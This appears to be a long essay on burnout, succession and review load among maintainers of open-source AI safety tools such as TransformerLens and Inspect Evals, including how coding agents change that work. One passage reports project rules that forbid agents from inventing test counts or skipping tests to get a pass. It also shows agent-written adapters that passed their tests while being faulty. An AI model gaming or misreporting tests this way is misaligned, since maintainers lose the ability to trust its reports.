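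- they were experiencing burnout (44%);
- the pay wasn't enough to make it worthwhile (38%);
- the work took too much time (36%).

Of the 58% of respondents who had quit or considered quitting, 44% gave burnout as a reason, which is about a quarter of the whole sample. Respondents could pick several reasons, and the reasons overlap. Someone exhausted by two jobs may choose burnout, time and competing priorities.

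The 44% figure is also older than it may look. Sonar's page has no date, but Grams says in *Maintainer burnout is real* that Tidelift ran the survey in late 2022. The 2024 questions were about what maintainers disliked. Half said they weren't paid enough or at all, 48% felt underappreciated, 43% said the work added to their stress and 32% said it was lonely. Only 17% said the work took too much of their time, down from 31% in 2021.

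The German government's Sovereign Tech Fund ran a separate survey in spring 2024 and received 536 responses. Swillus (2024), in *What open source maintainers shared with us*, reports that 33% of respondents were unpaid but wanted pay, around 30% earned something but not enough to live on, and 31% worked alone. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* gives a much higher figure for unpaid maintainers, but both can be right because the 33% excludes those who are happy to remain unpaid.

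Miranda Heath, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, has done the most detailed recent work on causes. She analysed more than 50 articles, videos and online discussions about burnout and spoke to eight developers, as she explained in a 2026 talk, Heath's *Burnout in open source*. By October 2026, when she spoke at Open Source Summit Europe (2026), she had identified five causes:

1. Developers find it hard to get paid.
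2. The workload is heavy, often on top of a full-time job.
3. Reviewing code and sorting requests is less satisfying than writing something new.
4. Some users are rude or demanding.
5. Maintainers feel responsible for everyone who depends on the project, and believe nobody would replace them.

Heath explains burnout through the balance between what a job demands and what it gives back. Interesting work, fair pay, freedom and colleagues' support all help people cope with a heavy load. This seems to describe the problem well, but her study can't be used to estimate how common burnout is, because she chose material that was already about it. She reports that 73% of software developers have experienced burnout, but that figure includes closed-source developers, so it doesn't show that open source is worse.

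| Study | Date | Who took part | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidelift's second survey | Late 2022 | Hundreds of maintainers | Tidelift |
| Tidelift's third survey | Mid-2024 | More than 400 maintainers | Tidelift |
| Sovereign Tech Fund's survey | Spring 2024 | 536 respondents | German public agency |
| Heath's study | 2025–26 | More than 50 texts and eight developers | Sentry, a software company |

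All of these organisations had a stake in the subject. Tidelift built its business on the idea that companies should pay maintainers. The Sovereign Tech Fund was designing a paid fellowship and asked people whether they would be interested, which probably attracted maintainers who wanted money. Sentry paid for Heath's work through its Open Source Pledge, a campaign to get companies to fund maintainers, according to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*. A sponsor with a different business might have asked more about boredom or bad management and less about pay, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

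Self-selection could bias the figures in either direction. Unhappy maintainers have more reason to answer a survey about their problems, while those who have already left may never see it. Nesbitt also points out that short grants lead to one-off studies, so researchers rarely follow the same maintainers long enough to see who leaves.

There don't appear to be separate figures for AI safety maintainers. Salaried staff at AISI are in a very different position from the unpaid hobbyists in Tidelift's sample. People like Anthony Duong, who worked on Inspect without pay for five months after his grants ran out, are closer to those hobbyists, but we can't infer from this whether any particular person was burnt out.

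### How TransformerLens changed hands

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022, and Joseph Bloom later took over its maintenance, though someone else may have maintained it between them or alongside Bloom. Bloom's Manifund profile describes him as "one of two current maintainers" but doesn't name the other, who could have been Nanda. MATS's *Joseph Bloom* profile calls him the package's former maintainer.

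Around the start of 2024, Bloom told his funders that he had moved his research to sparse autoencoders, after checking the change with the two main donors. That March, he asked Bryce Meyer to take over TransformerLens, but he didn't give his change in research interests as the reason.

Meyer and the project's contributors cleared the backlog of pull requests in his first month, so the quick handover did no obvious lasting harm. It helped that Bloom was still working on the companion library, SAELens.

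The handover from Meyer to Jonah Larson was slower. The two had worked together before, and Larson spent months following and then contributing to the project before he became primary maintainer in February 2026. Much of the new design already existed by then. Larson called Meyer "an invaluable resource" while he was finishing the release, which came out two months later.

Larson also had a written plan to work from. Meyer had published a roadmap when he took over in 2024, with goals for the next month, three months and year. It proposed the wrapper and a tool to check that a model gave matching results in TransformerLens and Hugging Face, and version 3.0 has both. Meyer had also named two old features to remove in 3.0, and Larson removed them. Larson then published his own roadmap with the same three timeframes.

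A roadmap like this helps a successor because it records what the maintainers have promised users. It saves the new maintainer from reconstructing old decisions from hundreds of issues, though it can't replace months of working with somebody who knows the code.

Larson wrote that Meyer needed to take a step back but didn't say why, and it would be a mistake to infer a reason from surveys of other people. TransformerLens still listed Meyer as a maintainer alongside Larson in mid-2026, so he hadn't left the project altogether.

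It is hard to say which part of this handover mattered most. Larson had overlap, an existing working relationship and a plan, but Meyer also did well with much less preparation. The main difference may be that Meyer could start by reviewing other people's small changes, while Larson had to finish a redesign that affected almost every user.

### How many people would have to leave?

The truck factor is a rough measure of how vulnerable a project is to losing its maintainers. It is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave the project in serious trouble. The name comes from imagining those people being hit by a truck, but the effect on the project would be the same if they left for new jobs.

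In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) use a project's file history to find the smallest group of people who are main authors of at least half its files. They estimate each file's main author or authors from who created it and how many changes each person has made.

Suppose a small interpretability library has ten files. Asha is the main author of four, Ben of three, Carla of two and Dmitri of one. If Asha leaves, the project loses the main author of 40% of its files, which is below the threshold. If Ben leaves too, the figure rises to 70%, so the truck factor is two. Now suppose only Ben leaves, and Asha gradually rewrites his three files. She becomes the main author of seven, and the truck factor falls to one. Users might not notice, because the remaining maintainers would still fix bugs and publish releases as before.

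Open-source projects commonly depend on very few people. Avelino and colleagues found a truck factor of one in 57% of 1,932 popular GitHub projects and two in another 25%. FOSS Force's *Open source powers the world, but who should keep it running* (2025) reports a survey in which almost three quarters of the projects had three or fewer maintainers.

There don't seem to be published truck factors for TransformerLens, nnsight or Inspect. Anyone could calculate them with the free program that Avelino and colleagues used, but would need to interpret the results carefully.

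Many people contribute to TransformerLens, but the project names only two maintainers. In one run of five consecutive entries on Ecosyste.ms from around the end of 2024, three contributors opened four pull requests, and Meyer opened the fifth entry, an issue. None of those pull requests could be merged until someone with authority accepted it. The truck-factor program might also count people who wrote many of the original files but left years ago, which would make the truck factor look higher than it is.

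J.J. Allaire and one other person had opened well over half of Inspect's pull requests by around September 2025, though pull requests are a crude substitute for file authorship. But Allaire kept working on Inspect after he co-founded Meridian Labs, which shows that a maintainer can leave an employer without leaving the tool. AISI can also assign or hire other engineers, which a volunteer project can't.

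The author list of nnsight's 2024 paper is a poor guide to who knows the current code. Running NDIF also takes knowledge that isn't in the code and that a truck factor wouldn't measure, such as what to do when a server in Illinois stops responding.

A more useful question for all three tools would be how many people could publish a release next week if the lead maintainer were away. Each project's team could answer it in a few minutes.

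### What happens after the core developers leave?

Avelino and colleagues found that 315 of the 1,932 projects they studied, or 16%, had lost all their core developers at some point. Of those, 41% recovered by gaining at least one new core developer, and 64% of the projects that recovered did so within a year.

Nourry and colleagues repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects and found much worse results. About 90% had lost their whole core team at least once, and only 27% of those had recovered. Their sample included projects with as few as 20 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), while the earlier study used the most popular ones.

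The studies also define abandonment differently. The earlier study counted developers as having abandoned a project if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent change, so it would miss a project where everyone stopped at the same time. Nourry and colleagues counted anyone who had made no changes for a year, which catches dead projects but may also count long breaks as departures. The true risk for a tool like TransformerLens is probably between 16% and 90%, which is too wide a range to plan around.

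The two studies also had opposite results on which projects recover. In the smaller study, the projects that recovered were younger and had fewer contributors than those that didn't, while in the larger one they were older and had more. A large group of past contributors therefore isn't much of a guarantee that a project will recover.

In both studies, most recovered projects had a single rescuer, one new core developer (86% of recoveries in the smaller study and 96% in the larger one). Some rescuers were newcomers to the project, but in just over half of the smaller study's recovered projects, all the new core developers had contributed before the old ones left.

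The six core developers of Point Cloud Library, a large project for processing 3D data, all started in 2011. Five had stopped by May 2014, and the last stopped in June 2015. Other people continued to make changes, but far fewer than before. Money didn't prevent the departures, although the nonprofit that supported the project also seems to have become inactive in 2014.

Maintainers tend to be more hopeful about their own projects. *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software* (2023) asked maintainers the same question three times over a year. Each time, between 53% and 59% of the 34 to 38 respondents expected their community to keep the project running if they couldn't, and only one or two said they would close it. The respondents may know their communities well, but the recovery rates of 41% and 27% suggest that some were too optimistic.

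### What could help?

The best evidence that pay helps comes from the maintainers who receive it. The Sovereign Tech Fellowship paid six maintainers in its 2025 pilot and has 14 fellows in 2026. One of them, hugovk, manages releases of the programming language Python. In *I'm delighted to rejoin the Sovereign Tech Fellowship*, hugovk writes that the money made it possible to prepare urgent releases without fitting them around a regular job, and to train the next release manager. The first year's work included 55 releases and a dashboard that helped the team close hundreds of issues.

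This is a convincing account of what paid time makes possible, but it comes from one grateful recipient, with no comparison to maintainers who applied and were turned down. Pay also can't solve everything, since lost interest was a more common reason for quitting than low pay in Tidelift's survey. Heath, in *Burnout in Open Source*, adds that funding could increase burnout if the funder starts to dictate the work, because people who lose control over their work are more likely to burn out.

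Paying for a second maintainer should help more than giving the first one a raise, since it also raises the truck factor, but the difference may be smaller than one would hope. Avelino and colleagues found that about two thirds of the projects that lost their whole core team had a truck factor of one. Combining this with their other figures suggests that roughly 19% of projects with one core developer lost their whole core team, compared with 13% of projects with more. This estimate is rough because they measured the truck factors at different times. The gap may also exist because well-run projects attract more maintainers.

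Few maintainers get this kind of money. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that in Tidelift's 2024 survey, 3% of maintainers had received income from open-source foundations and 1% from governments. Inspect and NDIF are unusual in having such funding.

Experienced maintainers often recommend **limiting support**. Open Source Guides' *Maintaining balance for open source maintainers*, which draws on a workshop with 40 maintainers, advises setting clear boundaries. People interviewed for the Linux Foundation's *Lessons from Maintainers of the World's Most Critical Software* suggested taking breaks, automating routine tasks and doing less unpaid administration. Heath found that developers who avoided burnout ignored bug reports that lacked a minimal example reproducing the fault, and put only as much effort into a review as the author had put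 into the code. The last rule has become more useful as AI makes it easier to submit code that nobody has thought about.

All of this advice is sensible, but it comes from people who coped, and nobody seems to have measured whether maintainers who adopt such limits stay longer. The Inspect Evals team could check the effect of restricting who may submit code by comparing its review hours and response times before and after the change.

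Limits also have a drawback, because a maintainer who ignores strangers may turn away the next maintainer. Avelino and colleagues asked 33 developers who had rescued projects what had helped them. The most common answer, given by 41% of those who replied to the question, was friendly and active owners.

A project should look for successors among its users. In the same survey, more than half of the rescuers had got involved because they used the software themselves. Lack of time was the most common obstacle, but 19% had trouble getting permission to change the main repository, sometimes because the old maintainers had disappeared. A maintainer can easily prevent that problem by giving a trusted colleague the right to accept changes and publish releases long before it is needed.

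A new co-maintainer has to be someone the current maintainer has good reason to trust. The attack on xz utils, a widely used compression tool, became public in March 2024. The attacker used a false name, spent years making helpful contributions, and became a co-maintainer before adding a back door. An overloaded maintainer is an easy target for this kind of attack. Larson's earlier work with Meyer gave TransformerLens much better protection than a record of accepted pull requests would have.

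**Retiring a tool openly.** Sometimes the best way for maintainers to reduce their work is to retire a tool or feature and tell users about it. METR did this with Vivaria by telling new users to choose Inspect. In TransformerLens 2.0, Meyer removed a recently added feature for sparse autoencoders and sent users to SAELens. Larson has told users well in advance that he intends to remove the old HookedTransformer loader in the next major version.

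There is very little research on how well announcing the end of support works, and Avelino and colleagues even excluded projects whose owners had labelled them as unmaintained. An announcement still clearly helps users, because they can move to another tool before something breaks. A maintainer who can't find a successor could write one in an afternoon, and it should at least say when support will end, what to use instead and whether somebody else may take over the name.

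## Do AI coding agents reduce the need for maintainers?

So far, coding agents have changed what maintainers do more than they have reduced the need for maintainers. These AI systems can read a project's code, change it, run the tests and open a pull request. They have made tool code much quicker to write, and TransformerLens has used them to cover about three times as many model families with the same two maintainers. But someone still has to judge whether each change is correct, and agents also let strangers send in more changes than a small team can read.

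### What agents already write

When TransformerLens 3.0 came out in April 2026, Larson was still building a tool that would have Claude draft the foundation of an adapter. TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for coding agents, now includes a command for adding a model. A contributor types the command with the model's name, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works through writing, registering and testing the adapter.

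In summer 2026 TransformerLens merged a pull request that names Claude Fable 5 as a co-author and adds adapters for dozens of architectures, including models for translation, speech, images and DNA sequences. The project now lists more than 15,000 models from over 140 families, up from 9,000 models and 48 architectures at the launch of version 3.0.

The work also uncovered old bugs. One had left parts of the library permanently in training mode, so dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's activations during training, could stay on during an experiment. The same prompt could give different results each time. A small test model for one of the new adapters happened to use dropout, which revealed the bug.

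Inspect Evals uses agents for repairs. Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md* describes 11 workflows, including one for a failing test. A person gives the agent a link to the failed run, and the agent then:

1. creates a branch, which is a separate line of work on the code;
2. finds the failing test and tries out fixes locally;
3. checks whether the fix could change scores, in which case it has to follow the versioning rules;
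4. removes any code it added only to diagnose the problem;
5. opens a draft pull request that links to the failure and explains the repair.

Agents can also write tools for a single experiment. In another of these workflows, the agent writes throwaway code to search one evaluation's logs for a problem specific to that test. The developers of vLLM-Lens, AISI's fast interpretability tool, found that agents could add new hooks fairly easily. A researcher who needs one extra measurement may therefore not have to wait for a maintainer. But the agents struggled to reason about vLLM's internals, so the developers wrote an overview of how vLLM-Lens and vLLM fit together. Writing such an overview is a maintainer's job, and the use of agents made it more urgent.

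### What the tests missed

Agent-written code can also pass its tests and still be wrong, as happened in the big TransformerLens pull request. The adapter for AFMoE, a mixture-of-experts design, scored perfectly in the first three test phases on a tiny model with random weights. On a real six-billion-parameter model, switching on the optional weight processing raised the loss from 2.34 to 10.87, although the adapter still passed the other phases.

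A later review found two more faults. In compatibility mode, the adapter for GLM models crashed, and the one for StarCoder2 gave slightly wrong scores with no error message. The automatic checks had missed both because the only comparisons that would have caught them needed the old HookedTransformer as a reference, and the sweep ran without it. The commit message refers to a "senior review" but doesn't indicate whether a person or another agent did it.

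The review also found a lot of repeated code. Six adapters for related language models, five of them new, shrank from 948 lines to 282 once the shared parts were in one place. Otherwise, a maintainer would have had to make the same correction six times.

Most of the coverage has not been checked on real models. After the July update, the registry listed 15,585 supported models, but only 1,109 (about 7%) had passed verification. Many of the largest were too big for the machine that ran the checks. Each new adapter also adds later work, since every minor release of Hugging Face's Transformers library can break adapters, according to the agent instructions. An agent can rerun the checks, but a person still has to supply the hardware and interpret any failures.

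In a smaller contribution, an outside developer worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on code for loading saved analysis files. A reviewer pointed out that real files store one value under a different name from the one the code expected, so the library would have rejected them. The first test hadn't caught this because its sample file didn't match the real format. The contributor needed three rounds of corrections, and the reviewer had to know the format to ask for them.

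TransformerLens's rules for agents prohibit inventing test counts, skipping a test to get a passing result, and blaming rounding for a numerical difference without evidence. The rules also state that reviewers rerun the tests. The maintainers probably wouldn't have written these rules unless they expected agents to break them.

### How cheaper code can lengthen the queue

Writing code faster can leave maintainers further behind, as a calculation with hypothetical numbers shows. A project's maintainers have a combined 40 hours a week, which they divide between their own coding and reviewing other people's changes.

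| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor's writing time per change | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Submissions per week | 20 | 30 |
| Review time per submission | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Review time needed per week | 30 hours | 45 hours |
| Maintainers' own coding per week | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| Time left for review per week | 30 hours | 36 hours |
| Growth of the backlog per week | 0 | 6 submissions |

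If *s* is the number of submissions per week, *h* the hours available for review and *r* the hours each review takes, the backlog grows each week by

*s* − *h*/*r* = 30 − 36/1.5 = 6

After half a year, 156 pull requests are waiting, and clearing them would take six and a half weeks even if nobody submitted anything new. Yet the total labour per change has fallen from 7.5 hours to 2.5, so each contributor would reasonably think the project had become more efficient.

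The maintainers could keep up by accepting only 24 submissions a week, or by cutting the review time to 1.2 hours, which might be possible with an AI reviewer that finds the obvious mistakes first. But if quicker reviews attract 36 submissions a week instead of 30, the backlog again grows by six a week.

The example assumes a project that is only just keeping up at the start. That is optimistic, because Arcadia Impact was already short of review time for Inspect Evals in autumn 2025.

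### What studies have found

The best evidence that review work shifts to experienced people comes from before coding agents existed. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compares Microsoft-owned open-source projects before and after the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a programmer typed. The preview supported only some programming languages well, so the study compares projects in those languages with projects in others.

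Less active contributors made 43.5% more code changes and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. The core developers reviewed 6.5% more code changes and made 19% fewer of their own. Pull requests needed 2.4% more revision before they met the projects' standards. That increase is small, so most of the added burden probably came from the number of submissions. An agent that writes a whole pull request could have a larger effect, or a smaller one if its code is better than Copilot's 2021 suggestions.

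Using AI to review pull requests doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) treated GitHub's introduction of an AI reviewer in February 2025 as a natural experiment. Projects that adopted it had a sharp rise in pull requests and review work at first. Over time, people submitted fewer pull requests, while automated accounts kept submitting more. Pull requests from people got through review faster, but those from automated accounts took longer.

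This is weaker evidence about agents than it looks, because most of the automated accounts were simple programs that follow fixed rules, for example to update a dependency. AI agents' accounts made only 1.7% of the pull requests. Someone who used an agent but submitted the result under their own name presumably counted as human.

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examines 33,707 pull requests written by agents. Projects merged 28.3% of them almost immediately, mostly narrow, routine changes. But when a reviewer's feedback was a matter of judgement, agents often abandoned the pull request after the maintainer had spent time on it. The researchers trained a model to predict which pull requests would need the most review effort, using simple features such as the size of the change. The 20% it ranked highest included 69% of the demanding ones. This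 could help a maintainer decide what to read first, though a large change isn't always a bad one.

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) says GitHub reported more than 17 million pull requests from agents per month in June 2026. The paper also cites figures from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking developers' work. Across 22,000 developers, the median time in review was more than five times as long when their organisations used AI most as when they used it least, and the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3%. Other things may have changed between those periods. The figures also may not apply to open-source projects, where volunteers can ignore a stranger's pull request more easily than a company's staff can ignore a colleague's.

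Individual projects report the same pressure. The team behind cURL, a widely used data transfer program, stopped paying for security reports in January 2026 after a surge of poor AI-generated ones. Neil (2026), an open-source maintainer, now gets more pull requests where users would once have reported a problem, and suspects that many come from people who don't use the software. Reviewers at Wagtail, a website-building project, have noticed more changes that go well beyond the task, but have no more capacity to review them. Hugging Face warns contributors to Transformers that reviews may be slow and that it may close some pull requests without reviewing them.

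None of this research measured AI safety tools separately. These tools may be easier to maintain than more famous projects, because fewer people would pick them at random to build up a public record of contributions.

### The rules for machine-written code

Inspect Evals encourages contributors to use agents but requires a person to stay responsible. Inspect Evals sets these rules:

- a person must review and test any production code from an agent before submitting it;
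- an agent may open a pull request only as a draft, which its user then checks and marks as ready;
- contributors must write their own replies to human reviewers;
- AI may write the first description of a change and may answer comments labelled as AI-generated;
- the maintainers label their own AI-generated comments.

The maintainers say they are happy to accept good AI-generated code but don't want to talk to an AI that isn't labelled as one. This seems sensible, because reviewers ask questions partly to test whether the contributor understands the change, and an answer from a model is much less useful for that. The maintainers also think that agents currently work best with a person, but describe this as a judgement from experience that could change.

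The project later became much more restrictive, in two steps. On 8 May 2026 it stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Inspect Evals says the collection had grown too large to maintain quality and compatibility in a single package, and doesn't cite AI as a reason. The second step was to accept pull requests only from pre-approved contributors. This rule was already on the page for an earlier version, Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, and still applied in November. The notice from Generality Labs gives no reason for the rule.

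A surge in AI-generated code could explain the rule, and the timing would fit. The team had also been short of reviewers since at least 2025, which could explain it just as well.

Whatever the reason, the rule makes sense when code is easy to produce. Outsiders supply evidence of a fault, such as a log showing that a scorer rejected a correct answer, and the maintainers can have an agent write the fix. The evidence is harder to replace than an outsider's code. tldraw's *stay away from my trash*, by a maintainer of a drawing-software project who uses AI tools himself, argues that if writing code has become the easy part, a project gains little from having a stranger do it.

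Other projects have chosen different limits. Ladybird, a web browser, takes code only from its maintainers, and GitHub now lets any project cap the number of open pull requests from outsiders or block them entirely. The mypy project, which makes a Python code checker, mostly leaves the choice to contributors but discourages newcomers from using language models. *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, a forum discussion, quotes mypy's explanation that it wants long-term contributors who understand the code.

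Clear instructions can also improve the pull requests agents submit. AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, warned agents that it would automatically close any pull request that didn't follow its template. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, the agents complied before the project had to close anything. GitHub sells coding agents and benefits from such stories, but the rule takes little effort to try.

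Most reviewers don't seem to want a ban on AI-written contributions. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries, who didn't treat AI authorship alone as grounds for rejection. They wanted a limited change with a reason that fitted the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, a contributor who answered questions, and someone to maintain the code after it was merged. These are questionnaire answers, and tired reviewers with a long backlog may be less patient in practice.

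### Are shared tools still worth having?

If an agent can write a private tool in an afternoon, a researcher has less reason to learn a large shared one. The private tool can also leave out everything the experiment doesn't need. Before Apollo Research moved to Inspect, it warned that a more general library might be harder to develop with and debug than its own. For a chart, a log search or an unusual measurement that nobody will repeat, a private tool is now often the better choice.

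Comparability is a stronger reason to share evaluation software. Small differences in the program around a model can change its score substantially, as happened when Amanfu moved scBench into Inspect Evals. If five organisations each asked an agent to build that test, they could easily get five sets of time limits, tools and scoring rules, and would then have to work out whether two scores differed because of the models or the software. Apollo called Inspect a "Schelling point", meaning an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it, and an agent can't create that expectation by writing better code.

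Shared tools are also easier to **trust**, because more users means more chances to notice a fault. The author of a private tool may be the only person who ever reads its output. Agents make the shared version easier to check, because a researcher could ask one to rebuild an important test from its published description and see whether the scores agree. The agent shouldn't see the shared code, or it may copy the error. Even then, if the same AI model wrote both versions, it might misread the same ambiguous sentence both times.

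**Reproducibility** requires that other people can get the exact code and run it. A private tool can meet this standard if its author publishes it, but somebody has to keep it working as its dependencies change. Joe Skinner, an AISI researcher, told Arcadia Impact that Inspect Evals let him keep experiments consistent because the tests all ran on the same infrastructure. One-off scripts wouldn't give him that consistency, however good each one was.

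The Inspect Evals register is a compromise because it points to one exact version of code that the authors keep themselves. According to Inspect Evals, automatic checks confirm that this version exists and that its name isn't already taken. Claude then reads the code to see whether the test looks runnable, whether the description is accurate and whether there are security problems, such as code that steals passwords. None of these checks shows that the scores are right. A maintainer can overrule Claude, and an author can appeal a decision.

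TransformerLens similarly accepts adapters from outside packages. Both projects keep a common core and let other people own the parts that vary, which is probably the best division for most of these tools. Sandboxes, model connections, log formats and hook names are worth maintaining together because their value comes from everyone using the same ones.

### What maintainers spend more time on

Agents are more likely to reduce a project's need for extra engineers than to replace the ones it has. TransformerLens couldn't safely go below two maintainers even if agents wrote every adapter, because one has to be able to take over from the other. A project that pays several people to write routine code might manage with fewer.

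The remaining work is harder to delegate. In review, the maintainer has to spot what a plausible change leaves out and refuse changes that work but would be a burden to keep. In testing, the important decision is what to compare. The StarCoder2 fault got through because of a gap in the checks, and a hundred more adapters tested the same way could have had the same problem. Design now includes deciding which code belongs in the shared library. With the register, the Inspect Evals team no longer has to handle a whole category of pull requests, which faster reviewing could not have achieved.

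Maintainers also have to write down what they know in a form that agents can use. One Inspect Evals workflow has an agent read old pull requests, issues and review comments, then summarise the project's conventions and common mistakes. The summary could also help a new maintainer, if somebody who knows the project's history checks it.

Training those new maintainers may be the most difficult part. People used to learn how a project worked by making small repairs and writing simple adapters, which are the jobs agents do best. According to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository*, the volunteer cohorts at Inspect Evals in 2025 were partly meant to build contributors' skills. The volunteers wrote new evaluations, which the project no longer accepts. Maintainers could keep some simple issues for people who want to learn, and ask them to explain their changes. Rahman and colleagues'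 respondents would give such newcomers a fair chance, since they cared more about how a person took part in the current review than about the person's reputation.
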